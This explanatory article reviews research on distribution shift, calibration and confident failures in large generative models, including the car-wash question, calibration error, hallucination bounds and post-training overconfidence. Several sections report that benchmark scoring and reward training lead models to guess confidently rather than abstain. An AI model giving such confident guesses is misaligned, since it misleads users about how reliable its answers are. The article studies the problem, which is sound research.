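# Distribution shift and confident failure in large generative models: evidence and limits of recombination

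## What are distribution shift, confident failure and recombination?

People use large language models and image generators on data that differs from the data the models were trained on. This difference is called distribution shift, and it often lowers a model's accuracy. That would matter less if the model's confidence fell too, since users could then set the doubtful answers aside. A confident failure is a wrong answer given with high confidence or without any sign of doubt. Recombination, which means combining parts or procedures learned separately, is one way a model could still get unfamiliar material right, but researchers disagree about how far to rely on it.

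A question that spread on social media in February 2026 gives a simple example of confident failure. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. They then put the question, in six phrasings and with the distance set at 100 metres, to seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Qwen and GPT-OSS families, and compared the probabilities of the words "walk" and "drive". Six of the models preferred "walk" in every phrasing, and only GPT-OSS-120B preferred "drive". The six models' average margins in favour of "walk" ranged from 2.2 to 13.8 in log-odds, or from roughly nine to one to a million to one.

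The test conditions matter. Li and colleagues read the probabilities immediately after the question, so the models had no room to write out intermediate steps. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a similar question 20 times in February 2026. It was never right with a bare prompt, but was right 85% of the time when the prompt made it set out the situation and the task before answering.

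Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is the right answer for short distances. The six failing models switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. One would expect this pattern from a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training data for a reason that fails outside it.

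### How training works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The algorithm minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens), which does not measure whether the text is true. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, note that the resulting probabilities reflect how plausible an answer is under the training data, which need not match the task at hand.

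Post-training comes next. In the common sequence that Yang and colleagues describe, the model first trains on good answers that people have written or labelled. A separate reward model then learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards outputs that score well. Developers of reasoning models usually add further reinforcement learning so that the model writes intermediate steps before it answers. Many image generators instead learn by reversing a process that adds noise to pictures, but they also fit the distribution of their training data.

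### Three kinds of shift

The training distribution is the mix of inputs and outputs on which a model was trained, with the frequency of each. Write x for an input, such as a prompt, and y for the right output. Distribution shift then means that

$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x,y).$$

The joint probability factors in two ways, P(x,y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) distinguishes the three standard kinds of distribution shift by which factor changes.

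In covariate shift, the inputs change, but the right output for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The equivalent for a language model would be training mostly on ordinary prose and then receiving a doctor's notes full of abbreviations. The meaning of the notes has not changed, but the model's training data contained few texts like them.

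Label shift is a change in how common each output is, while the inputs that go with each output stay the same. Suppose a language model sorts customer messages into complaints and praise. One in ten messages in its training data was a complaint, but after a product recall, eight in ten new messages are complaints. Complaints read as they did before, but a model that leans towards "praise" in doubtful cases will now be wrong more often.

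Concept shift changes the right output for the same input. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word that used to signal a negative opinion but becomes slang for something good. Yang and colleagues mention the question of which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain, which was once the correct answer, over Inter Miami.

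Papers define the third category differently. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* reserves it for cases in which P(x) stays fixed, whereas Tamang and colleagues let P(x) vary and also include new classes, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is shown a fox. They add that the shifts tend to occur together in practice. Some variables that differ between training and use may also be ones that a language model cannot capture from the text, a problem that *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines.

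A distribution shift does not always cause failure. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the effect depends on which features changed and how robust the system is to those changes. Tamang and colleagues likewise describe language models as fairly resilient to mild covariate shift, but say performance can drop abruptly when the shift is severe.

The term out-of-distribution (OOD) covers both inputs that are rare in the training distribution and inputs that are absent from it, and the two cases call for different explanations. A model has some evidence about a rare fact or a language with little written text, so one can ask how much evidence is enough. It has no direct evidence about a language invented after training ended, so any right answer must come from the prompt or from what the model learned elsewhere. Whether an input counts as rare or absent also depends on the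 level of description. Almost any long prompt is new as an exact string of words, even when its vocabulary, grammar and subject are all common. A claim that a model has never seen an input should therefore specify whether the wording, the fact, the format or the combination is new.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its answer. Researchers can measure it from the token probabilities, as Li and colleagues did, by asking the model for a percentage, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Jo's 20 wrong answers to a question with two options come close to full agreement on the wrong one.

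Each reading has problems, several of which Yang and colleagues list. Companies often withhold token probabilities from users. Stated confidence may reflect accidental features of the training text. Repeated sampling can take 2 to 20 or more times as much computation, and it is hard to interpret for a request like "tell me a joke", which has many good answers. Tone is weaker evidence than any of the three. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces a sample reply in which a chat assistant calls walking "definitely faster and more convenient". The reply is a confident failure in that it shows no doubt, but it gives no probability.

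Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, then 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE), for which one sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

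N is the number of answers, S the number of bins and |B_s| the number of answers in bin s. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, which fall into three bins:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Above 0.8 | 50 | 0.95 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

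The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.145. The formula uses absolute gaps, so the total does not show that the model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the highest. The confident failures are the 15 wrong answers in the top bin. One in twenty answers given at 95% confidence should be wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated model would produce two or three wrong answers there. A single striking mistake therefore does not prove that a model is badly calibrated.

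A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful either. This model was right 66 times in 100. If it had given every answer 66% confidence, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would no longer have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. A drop in accuracy also does not by itself make a model overconfident. If accuracy and confidence both fall from 90% to 60%, the model remains calibrated.

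### Where the concern came from

Dario Amodei and colleagues described this worry in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), before today's chat assistants existed. They wrote that a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its errors. Their evidence was informal; some of them had seen this happen in systems they were training. They wanted systems under distribution shift to often perform well and to recognise when they are performing badly. They warned that without this recognition, safety checks that rely on trained models may "fail silently and unpredictably". They also noted that many of the standard remedies of the time assumed pure covariate shift, which nobody can test without the correct outputs for the new data, and those are usually missing.

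Three years later Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured the effect on classifiers of images, text and online advertisements. They corrupted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption grew. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a plain network had a median ECE of 0.127 over the corrupted versions, and an ECE of 0.288 or more on a quarter of them. Temperature scaling, which rescales a model's outputs so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data, cut the median to 0.049, but ECE still rose steeply under strong corruption. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks lowered the median to 0.037.

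They also gave networks trained on handwritten digits a set of images that were not digits, and most methods still returned predictions with high confidence. These 2019 results do not carry over directly to generative models, because the classifiers chose from a fixed list of labels, while a language model generates its answer token by token. Knowing that confidence stayed high outside the training data also does not explain why it can.

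### Recombination

Suppose a model's training data shows how to reverse the letters of many words, such as "table", and contains "lantern" in many ordinary sentences but never reversed. A request to reverse "lantern" then pairs a known operation with a known word in a new way. If the model combines what it learned about reversing words with what it learned about the spelling of "lantern", it is recombining, even if it wrongly writes "nretal" instead of "nretnal".

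Compositional generalisation, the narrower term, means handling new combinations correctly when each part appeared in training only in other combinations. A high success rate over many withheld pairings is much better evidence of it than one correct reversal. The strength of the evidence also depends heavily on coverage, the share of possible parts, positions and pairings that the training data contains, because a model trained on nearly every pairing has little left to generalise to. It is disputed whether successful recombination counts as generalisation in a fuller sense.

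### When nobody outside the company knows the training data

All these definitions compare test data with training data, which the developers of most leading models do not publish. Guesses about what is out of distribution can therefore be wrong. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes an attempt to push GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, out of distribution by asking which colorless green ideas sleep furiously. GPT-3 answered with fluent nonsense. But the question borrows Noam Chomsky's famous example of a grammatical sentence without meaning, which textbooks have repeated for decades. The sentence was probably in the training data many times, though its use as a sincere question may have been rare.

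Researchers therefore use four substitutes. One is to count how often a fact, word or language occurs in public text and treat a low count as a sign that it was rare in training. However, developers filter and reweight public text and add licensed and machine-written material, so the count may be far from the real frequency. A search for exact wording also misses paraphrases and translations, so a count of zero does not prove absence.

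Events after the training cutoff, such as Messi's move, seem to be safer tests, since a model cannot have learned from text that did not yet exist. But later rounds of training can blur the cutoff, and a search tool removes it. These tests are also rather narrow. A model cannot work out where a footballer signed last week by generalising, so a wrong answer shows missing knowledge and perhaps a failure to abstain by responding that the answer is unknown. A new event may also be of a very familiar kind.

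The third substitute is to alter a well-known problem. In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues changed the last word to "Monday", which removes the trick. They gave 30 such pairs to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none in an extended reasoning mode. Average accuracy was 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. They did not measure confidence, and an assured tone would be weak evidence of it because their prompt asked for "one definitive answer".

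Altered problems are attractive because the two versions can be nearly identical, but the alteration must change only what the test intends. Fascendini and colleagues found that some of their altered riddles also had a valid trick answer, so they relaxed their scoring to allow for it. Li and colleagues audited 100 pairs from a looser set of rewrites, in which the versions differed in length by about ten words on average, and only four pairs met their standard for a minimal change. Altered riddles also test more than novelty. In the riddle study, the better a model had memorised an original, the less likely it was to solve the altered version, which suggests that the familiar text interfered. This interference is a real weakness in the models, but it is different from having no relevant knowledge to draw on.

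The remaining option is to train a model from scratch on data that the researchers chose themselves. They can then withhold a particular pairing and know that the model was not trained on it. However, such models are usually small and their data is often artificial. A failure in a small model trained on narrow data may disappear in a model trained on a large part of all written text.

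## Why does a model's confidence not fall when it leaves its training data?

Pretraining pushes a model's confidence towards its accuracy, but only on average over the training distribution. Rare inputs have little influence on that average, and inputs absent from the distribution have none. The model's confidence on such inputs depends on the network's design, how closely they resemble familiar ones, and later training. Confidence often does fall somewhat on unfamiliar inputs, but nothing in pretraining ensures that it falls as far as accuracy does.

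### Log-loss and calibration

The average of −log p that pretraining minimises is called log-loss. To see how minimising it affects calibration, take all the questions on which a model has confidence c, and suppose it gets a share a of them right. If each answer counts simply as right or wrong, the average loss on these questions and its slope are

$$L(c) = -a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c), \qquad \frac{dL}{dc}=\frac{c-a}{c(1-c)}.$$

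The slope is positive when confidence exceeds accuracy and negative when confidence is below it, so moving confidence toward accuracy reduces the loss. The loss is lowest when the two are equal (c = a), which means the model is calibrated.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time. By the formula above, its loss on them is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a distribution exactly when no such adjustment, based only on its confidence, can lower its loss there. They assume that pretraining gets close to this point. They find this plausible because it requires only that training pick up easily learned improvements, which a model can do while still being far from the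 best possible model.

The result holds for one distribution at a time. The loss over the training distribution is a weighted sum, ∑ P_train(x)L(x), so an input with zero probability in training contributes nothing to it. Two models could therefore have the same training loss even if one gives 99% confidence on that input and the other gives 10%.

Rare inputs contribute only slightly to the average loss. Suppose a model is 90% confident in every answer, and is right on 90% of familiar questions and 30% of unfamiliar ones. The last column below shows how much lower its average loss would be if it were 30% confident on the unfamiliar questions instead.

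| Share of unfamiliar questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points | Avoidable loss per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 89.94% | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 90% | 89.4% | 0.6 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 90% | 84% | 6 | 0.103 |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 30 | 0.516 |

The model is the same in every row. If 1% of its training questions are unfamiliar, it looks almost perfectly calibrated during training, but its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 points when half of its users' questions are unfamiliar. Lowering its confidence to 89.4% on every question would remove the average gap in the second row, but it would reduce the loss by only 0.0002 and leave the model almost as overconfident on unfamiliar questions. To do better, the model has to detect which questions are unfamiliar, and the training data has to contain enough of them for this to reduce the loss noticeably.

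Nakkiran and colleagues accept the same limit. When they apply their argument to a set of test questions, they assume that questions of that kind make up a reasonably sized part of the pretraining data.

### Calibration of meanings

Calibrated token probabilities do not automatically give calibrated answers. A model asked for the capital of France can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of the probability of the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 replies to each question, merged those with the same meaning and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

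Base models, which have only been pretrained, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. This held even for models with under a billion parameters, and for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard. Small models get many of those questions wrong, so their confidence must also have been low, and difficulty alone evidently does not cause overconfidence.

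They propose that a base model is calibrated on meanings if it can predict, before writing the first token, how its own answers will be distributed. To make a "Paris" answer less likely, the model has to shift probability from the first token on, which requires estimating what answer its reply will give. They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 base models to output their own answer distribution directly. The models that learned to do so more accurately were also better calibrated.

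This condition fails when a model writes out intermediate steps, because the final answer then depends on steps it has not yet written. On the mathematics problems, base models that reasoned step by step were poorly calibrated because they were underconfident. Their most common answer to grade-school problems was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. Reasoning can therefore improve accuracy and worsen calibration without producing confident failures.

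### Far from the training data

Where training does not constrain a model's confidence, the network's arithmetic determines it. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of classifier becomes almost certain of its answer far enough from the data in almost any direction. The proof relies on the function these networks apply between their layers, max(0, t), known as ReLU.

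A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within a region, the score of each class is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so the path cannot re-enter one that it has left, and beyond some value of α it stays in a single region for good. From there on each class's score changes in a straight line. Unless the network gives two classes exactly the same slopes, which hardly ever happens in a trained network, one class pulls ahead without limit. With two classes, the confidence in the leader is

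$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g\alpha+b)}},$$

where g > 0 is the difference between the slopes and b the difference between the constants. With g = 0.5 and b = 0, confidence is 62% at α = 1, 92% at α = 5 and 99.3% at α = 10. The input has not come to look any more like the leading class. It has only become larger.

Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence far from the training data, because it divides all the scores by a constant. But *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a change of architecture, adding a suitable extra class, keeps confidence in the original classes from growing without limit.

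The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images. A language model's input consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot be scaled up without limit either. The proof shows that high confidence need not reflect evidence, but it does not predict how confident a chat assistant will be about an obscure question.

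Their experiments on ordinary images gave a milder result. A network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test photographs. Its confidence was 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, 73.8% on classrooms and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. None of the ten labels fits these images, so every answer was wrong, and confidence should have fallen close to the 10% that a network with no information would give each class. Training the network to spread its confidence evenly on noise images, including ones altered to provoke high confidence, reduced the figure to 26.3% for house numbers, which look quite different from the training photographs. But it was still 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training ones but show other classes.

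Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that confidence usually does fall. They trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images but including one of text, and tested them on shifted versions such as noisy photographs and sketches. They compared the outputs with the best constant answer, the one that would minimise the training loss if the network gave it for every input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, this answer gives each class a probability of 10%. The more easily a small separate model could tell the test data from the training data, the closer the outputs came to the constant answer.

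They traced the cause in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The weights in each layer respond mainly to a few directions that training inputs use. An unfamiliar input has less of its signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the bias terms, constants that the network adds whatever the input. Together, these constants produced an output close to the best single answer a network could give if it ignored its input. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) offers some background, reporting that early in training, networks learn to match the overall frequency of each label before they use the input at all.

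The two findings are compatible. Hein and colleagues made an input larger without changing its direction, which strengthens the signal reaching the last layer. Kang and colleagues changed what the input contained while keeping its values in a normal range, which weakens that signal. The photographs of house numbers and classrooms fit the second pattern, because confidence on them dropped. But a drop from 95% to 80% is of little use when accuracy drops to zero. Ovadia and colleagues also found that calibration error grew as photographs became more corrupted. Kang and colleagues found exceptions to the drift towards a constant, including images altered on purpose to fool a network, and they cannot yet say exactly when the drift will occur.

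### What a model falls back on

Whether that drift leads to caution depends on the constant answer. A standard classifier has to pick a class even when all its probabilities are low. Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, whereas standard classifiers almost never did.

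Language models also fall back on a learned default when a question is unfamiliar. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, on questions it could answer and questions it could not. Pretraining gives a model useful associations for the familiar questions. On the others, it can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers tend to look like, and it later uses this pattern to answer unfamiliar questions. The default therefore reflects the unfamiliar part of the fine-tuning data rather than the average over all of it.

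They checked this by changing only the unfamiliar training examples. In one version, the right answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions were split evenly between B and C, while the answers to familiar ones were split evenly among all four letters. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model came to giving B and C a probability of 50% each. With trivia questions, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar examples with "I don't know", and the model gave this reply more often as new questions became less familiar. The model learned when to abstain only if the labels matched the gaps in its knowledge. When they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to random examples, it abstained about equally often on questions it could answer and questions it could not.

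These experiments did not measure calibration, but they help to distinguish a confident tone from a high probability. A model that falls back on the usual form of an answer will reply to a question about a birthday with a date, even if it has no information about the person. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each wrong reply sounded confident, but the variation suggests that the model gave none of the dates a high probability, so asking again would have shown that the answer was a guess. The car-wash question from February 2026 is a worse case, because the probabilities strongly favoured the wrong answer.

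### Errors without any shift

Kalai and colleagues also show that a model can invent facts even without distribution shift. They assume that the training data contains no errors and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Their argument compares generating statements with the seemingly easier task of classifying them as valid or invalid.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Make up a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are random errors, and classify a statement as valid whenever the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If this classifier is wrong on a share err_class of the items, the probability err that the language model generates an error satisfies

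$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

If the classifier accepts a tenth of all the false statements, the model must have given each of those statements a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a tenth of what it generates. If the classifier also rejects a tenth of the valid items, then a tenth of the training distribution lies on statements below that threshold, and the model must put about as much of its own probability there, up to a discrepancy of δ. Valid statements can take up at most |V|/|E| of this probability, so the rest goes to further errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

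The term δ is a weak measure of miscalibration, taken at a single probability threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would lower the log-loss, so successful pretraining should make δ small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones must then generate many wrong ones, and these errors result from fitting the training distribution well.

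For facts with no pattern behind them, they turn this into a figure. Let the singleton rate be the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. Alan Turing used the same quantity to estimate how much probability belongs to things that a sample has missed. With N training examples and at least m possible wrong answers to each question, the following holds with 99% probability:

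$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate}-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

If 20% of the birthday statements are singletons, one should expect a base model to get about 20% or more of birthdays wrong. The guaranteed minimum is close to 20% only when there is a lot of data. With δ = 0, it is 18% for 100 million examples but less than 8% for one million. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a related bound in 2024, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but that paper did not cover prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

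A program can avoid invention under the bound by looking up answers in a database and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it fits the distribution of human text badly, so its δ is large. The bound also does not imply overconfidence. A base model that gives each of 365 dates an equal probability is perfectly calibrated and will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a separate cause of error. Their example is asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training data in that form. By contrast, they conclude that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it was a poorer model for this task, though shift may have contributed. In ten trials V3 counted two or three Ds, when the word has one, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts such letters reliably by spelling the word out. Their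 conclusion assumes that the two models had similar training data.

### Why guessing pays

A calibrated model with little information about a birthday could still decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that models rarely learn to do so because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p expects p − k(1 − p) points from answering, so answering pays only if

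$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and penalties of 3 and 9 points raise that threshold to 75% and 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula, k = t/(1 − t) for penalty k and threshold t, gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and WildBench gave partial credit at best. The researchers propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold and the matching penalty in their instructions.

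The algebra shows the best strategy, but not what training has taught any particular model. Kang and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence on what models learn. They also trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning with two sets of rewards, both of which gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed more and more at random as questions became less familiar. When abstaining carried no penalty, it abstained instead. The rewards alone determined whether the model guessed or abstained on unfamiliar questions. It remains uncertain how much public benchmark scores influence the rewards that companies use.

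This incentive explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it does not by itself explain high confidence. A student who guesses on an exam, for example, may know that the answer is a guess.

### Recognising unfamiliar names

A model can abstain at the right moments only if it has an internal sign that it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a sign in Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many components, only a few of them active at once, to look for components that distinguished known names from unknown ones.

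Some components were active almost only on known names of all four types, and others almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-name component in Gemma 2 2B responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". It also tended to be active on titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The models' internal activity therefore reflected, at least in part, that these names were outside their knowledge.

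Ferrando and colleagues altered these components in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name component raised refusals to nearly 100% and also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the component's direction from the network's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name component reduced them only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning for refusals used a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining.

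This is one way a model could confidently invent an answer. If a name looks familiar because it is common or resembles a famous one, the unknown-name signal may stay weak even though the model has no facts about the person. Nothing then triggers a refusal, and the model produces an answer of the usual form. The experiments make this plausible, but Ferrando and colleagues artificially raised and lowered the signals and measured refusals rather than confidence. Their results are better evidence that the unknown-name signal causes refusals than that a known-name signal switches off a refusal that would otherwise occur. The mechanism also concerns names, whereas a model could recognise every word in the car-wash question and still get it wrong.

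### Post-training and the chat format

Reinforcement learning in post-training changes the objective that produced calibration. Suppose that, given the evidence available to a model, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. Log-loss is lowest when the model gives A 60% and B 40%. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, answering in those proportions gives an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while always answering A gives 0.60. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The model will then look overconfident when its confidence is measured by repeated sampling, even though its most common answer is the best one available.

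Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern in practice. The chat models they tested were often miscalibrated, typically overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, also with log-loss, were fairly well calibrated. A version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much worse calibrated.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked whether the training or the chat format causes overconfidence. The chat format is a template that marks which parts of a text come from the user and which from the assistant. They tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and measured confidence from the probabilities of all four answer letters.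 For each model, they compared the base version, the post-trained version without the template and the post-trained version with it.

Post-training made the models more accurate but less well calibrated. Average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.062 in the base models to 0.193 after post-training and 0.220 with the template added, so most of the increase came from the training itself. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with post-training and by another 1.1 with the template. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B, even though Gemma's accuracy improved from 49% to 58%.

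The format also affected confidence when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to judge an answer. They placed each of the four options in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Confidence in the same option was higher when it appeared as the assistant's answer, which they call an ownership bias. The difference averaged 15.8 points when they measured the probability of the word "true", 18.1 points for a stated percentage and 26.8 points on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The bias also appeared with open-ended questions and mathematics problems, though it was generally smaller on a test of common misconceptions.

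The difference varied widely around the average. For confidence stated as a percentage, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 in Qwen3 30B. Calling the answers the model's "own" is also imprecise, because in the multiple-choice tests the researchers inserted every option as the assistant's answer, including ones the model would not have chosen. The stated-percentage prompts also differed in wording, since one used "your answer" and the other "the answer", so position may not account for the whole difference.

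Presenting a model's answer as if the user had supplied it is an easy way to reduce the model's overconfidence, but does not eliminate it. Only one of the four options can be correct, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was roughly 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the assistant's answers, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones, so their results show overconfidence on an ordinary benchmark but not how much distribution shift would add to it.

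## How well can current models tell when they are likely to be wrong?

Current models are usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but their confidence falls less than their accuracy as questions get harder. They are therefore most overconfident on the questions they most often get wrong. Most of the evidence comes from hard questions, which aren't necessarily unfamiliar, so it shows the effect of difficulty more clearly than the effect of distribution shift.

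### Hard and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, with a preregistered analysis plan. Five were reasoning models, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six were chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

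The gap between models' confidence and their accuracy depended on the questions. Models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. But these question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies only the difficulty.

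In LifeEval, a model receives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability that a guess of k is within r years:

$$p(k,r)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Here S_i is the chance that the person survives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone of that age and sex dies before their next birthday. With a margin of one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the actual probability of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were 80.5% confident, and the actual probability was 92.0%. The probability of success rose by 82 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46.

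The questions keep the same wording and subject, and the models may have trained on the life tables. Difficulty can therefore cause overconfidence without any distribution shift. Michael and colleagues explain this by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. If confidence responds only partly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people.

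Reasoning models were much less overconfident than chat models on LifeEval. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, while chat models were 66.5% confident and scored 52.8%. Both groups guessed ages about equally well, close to the best possible score of 56.8%, and differed mainly in their confidence. When a question became 10 points harder, overconfidence rose by about 7 points in the chat models and less than 2 points in the reasoning models. In Claude Haiku 3 it rose by 10 points, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

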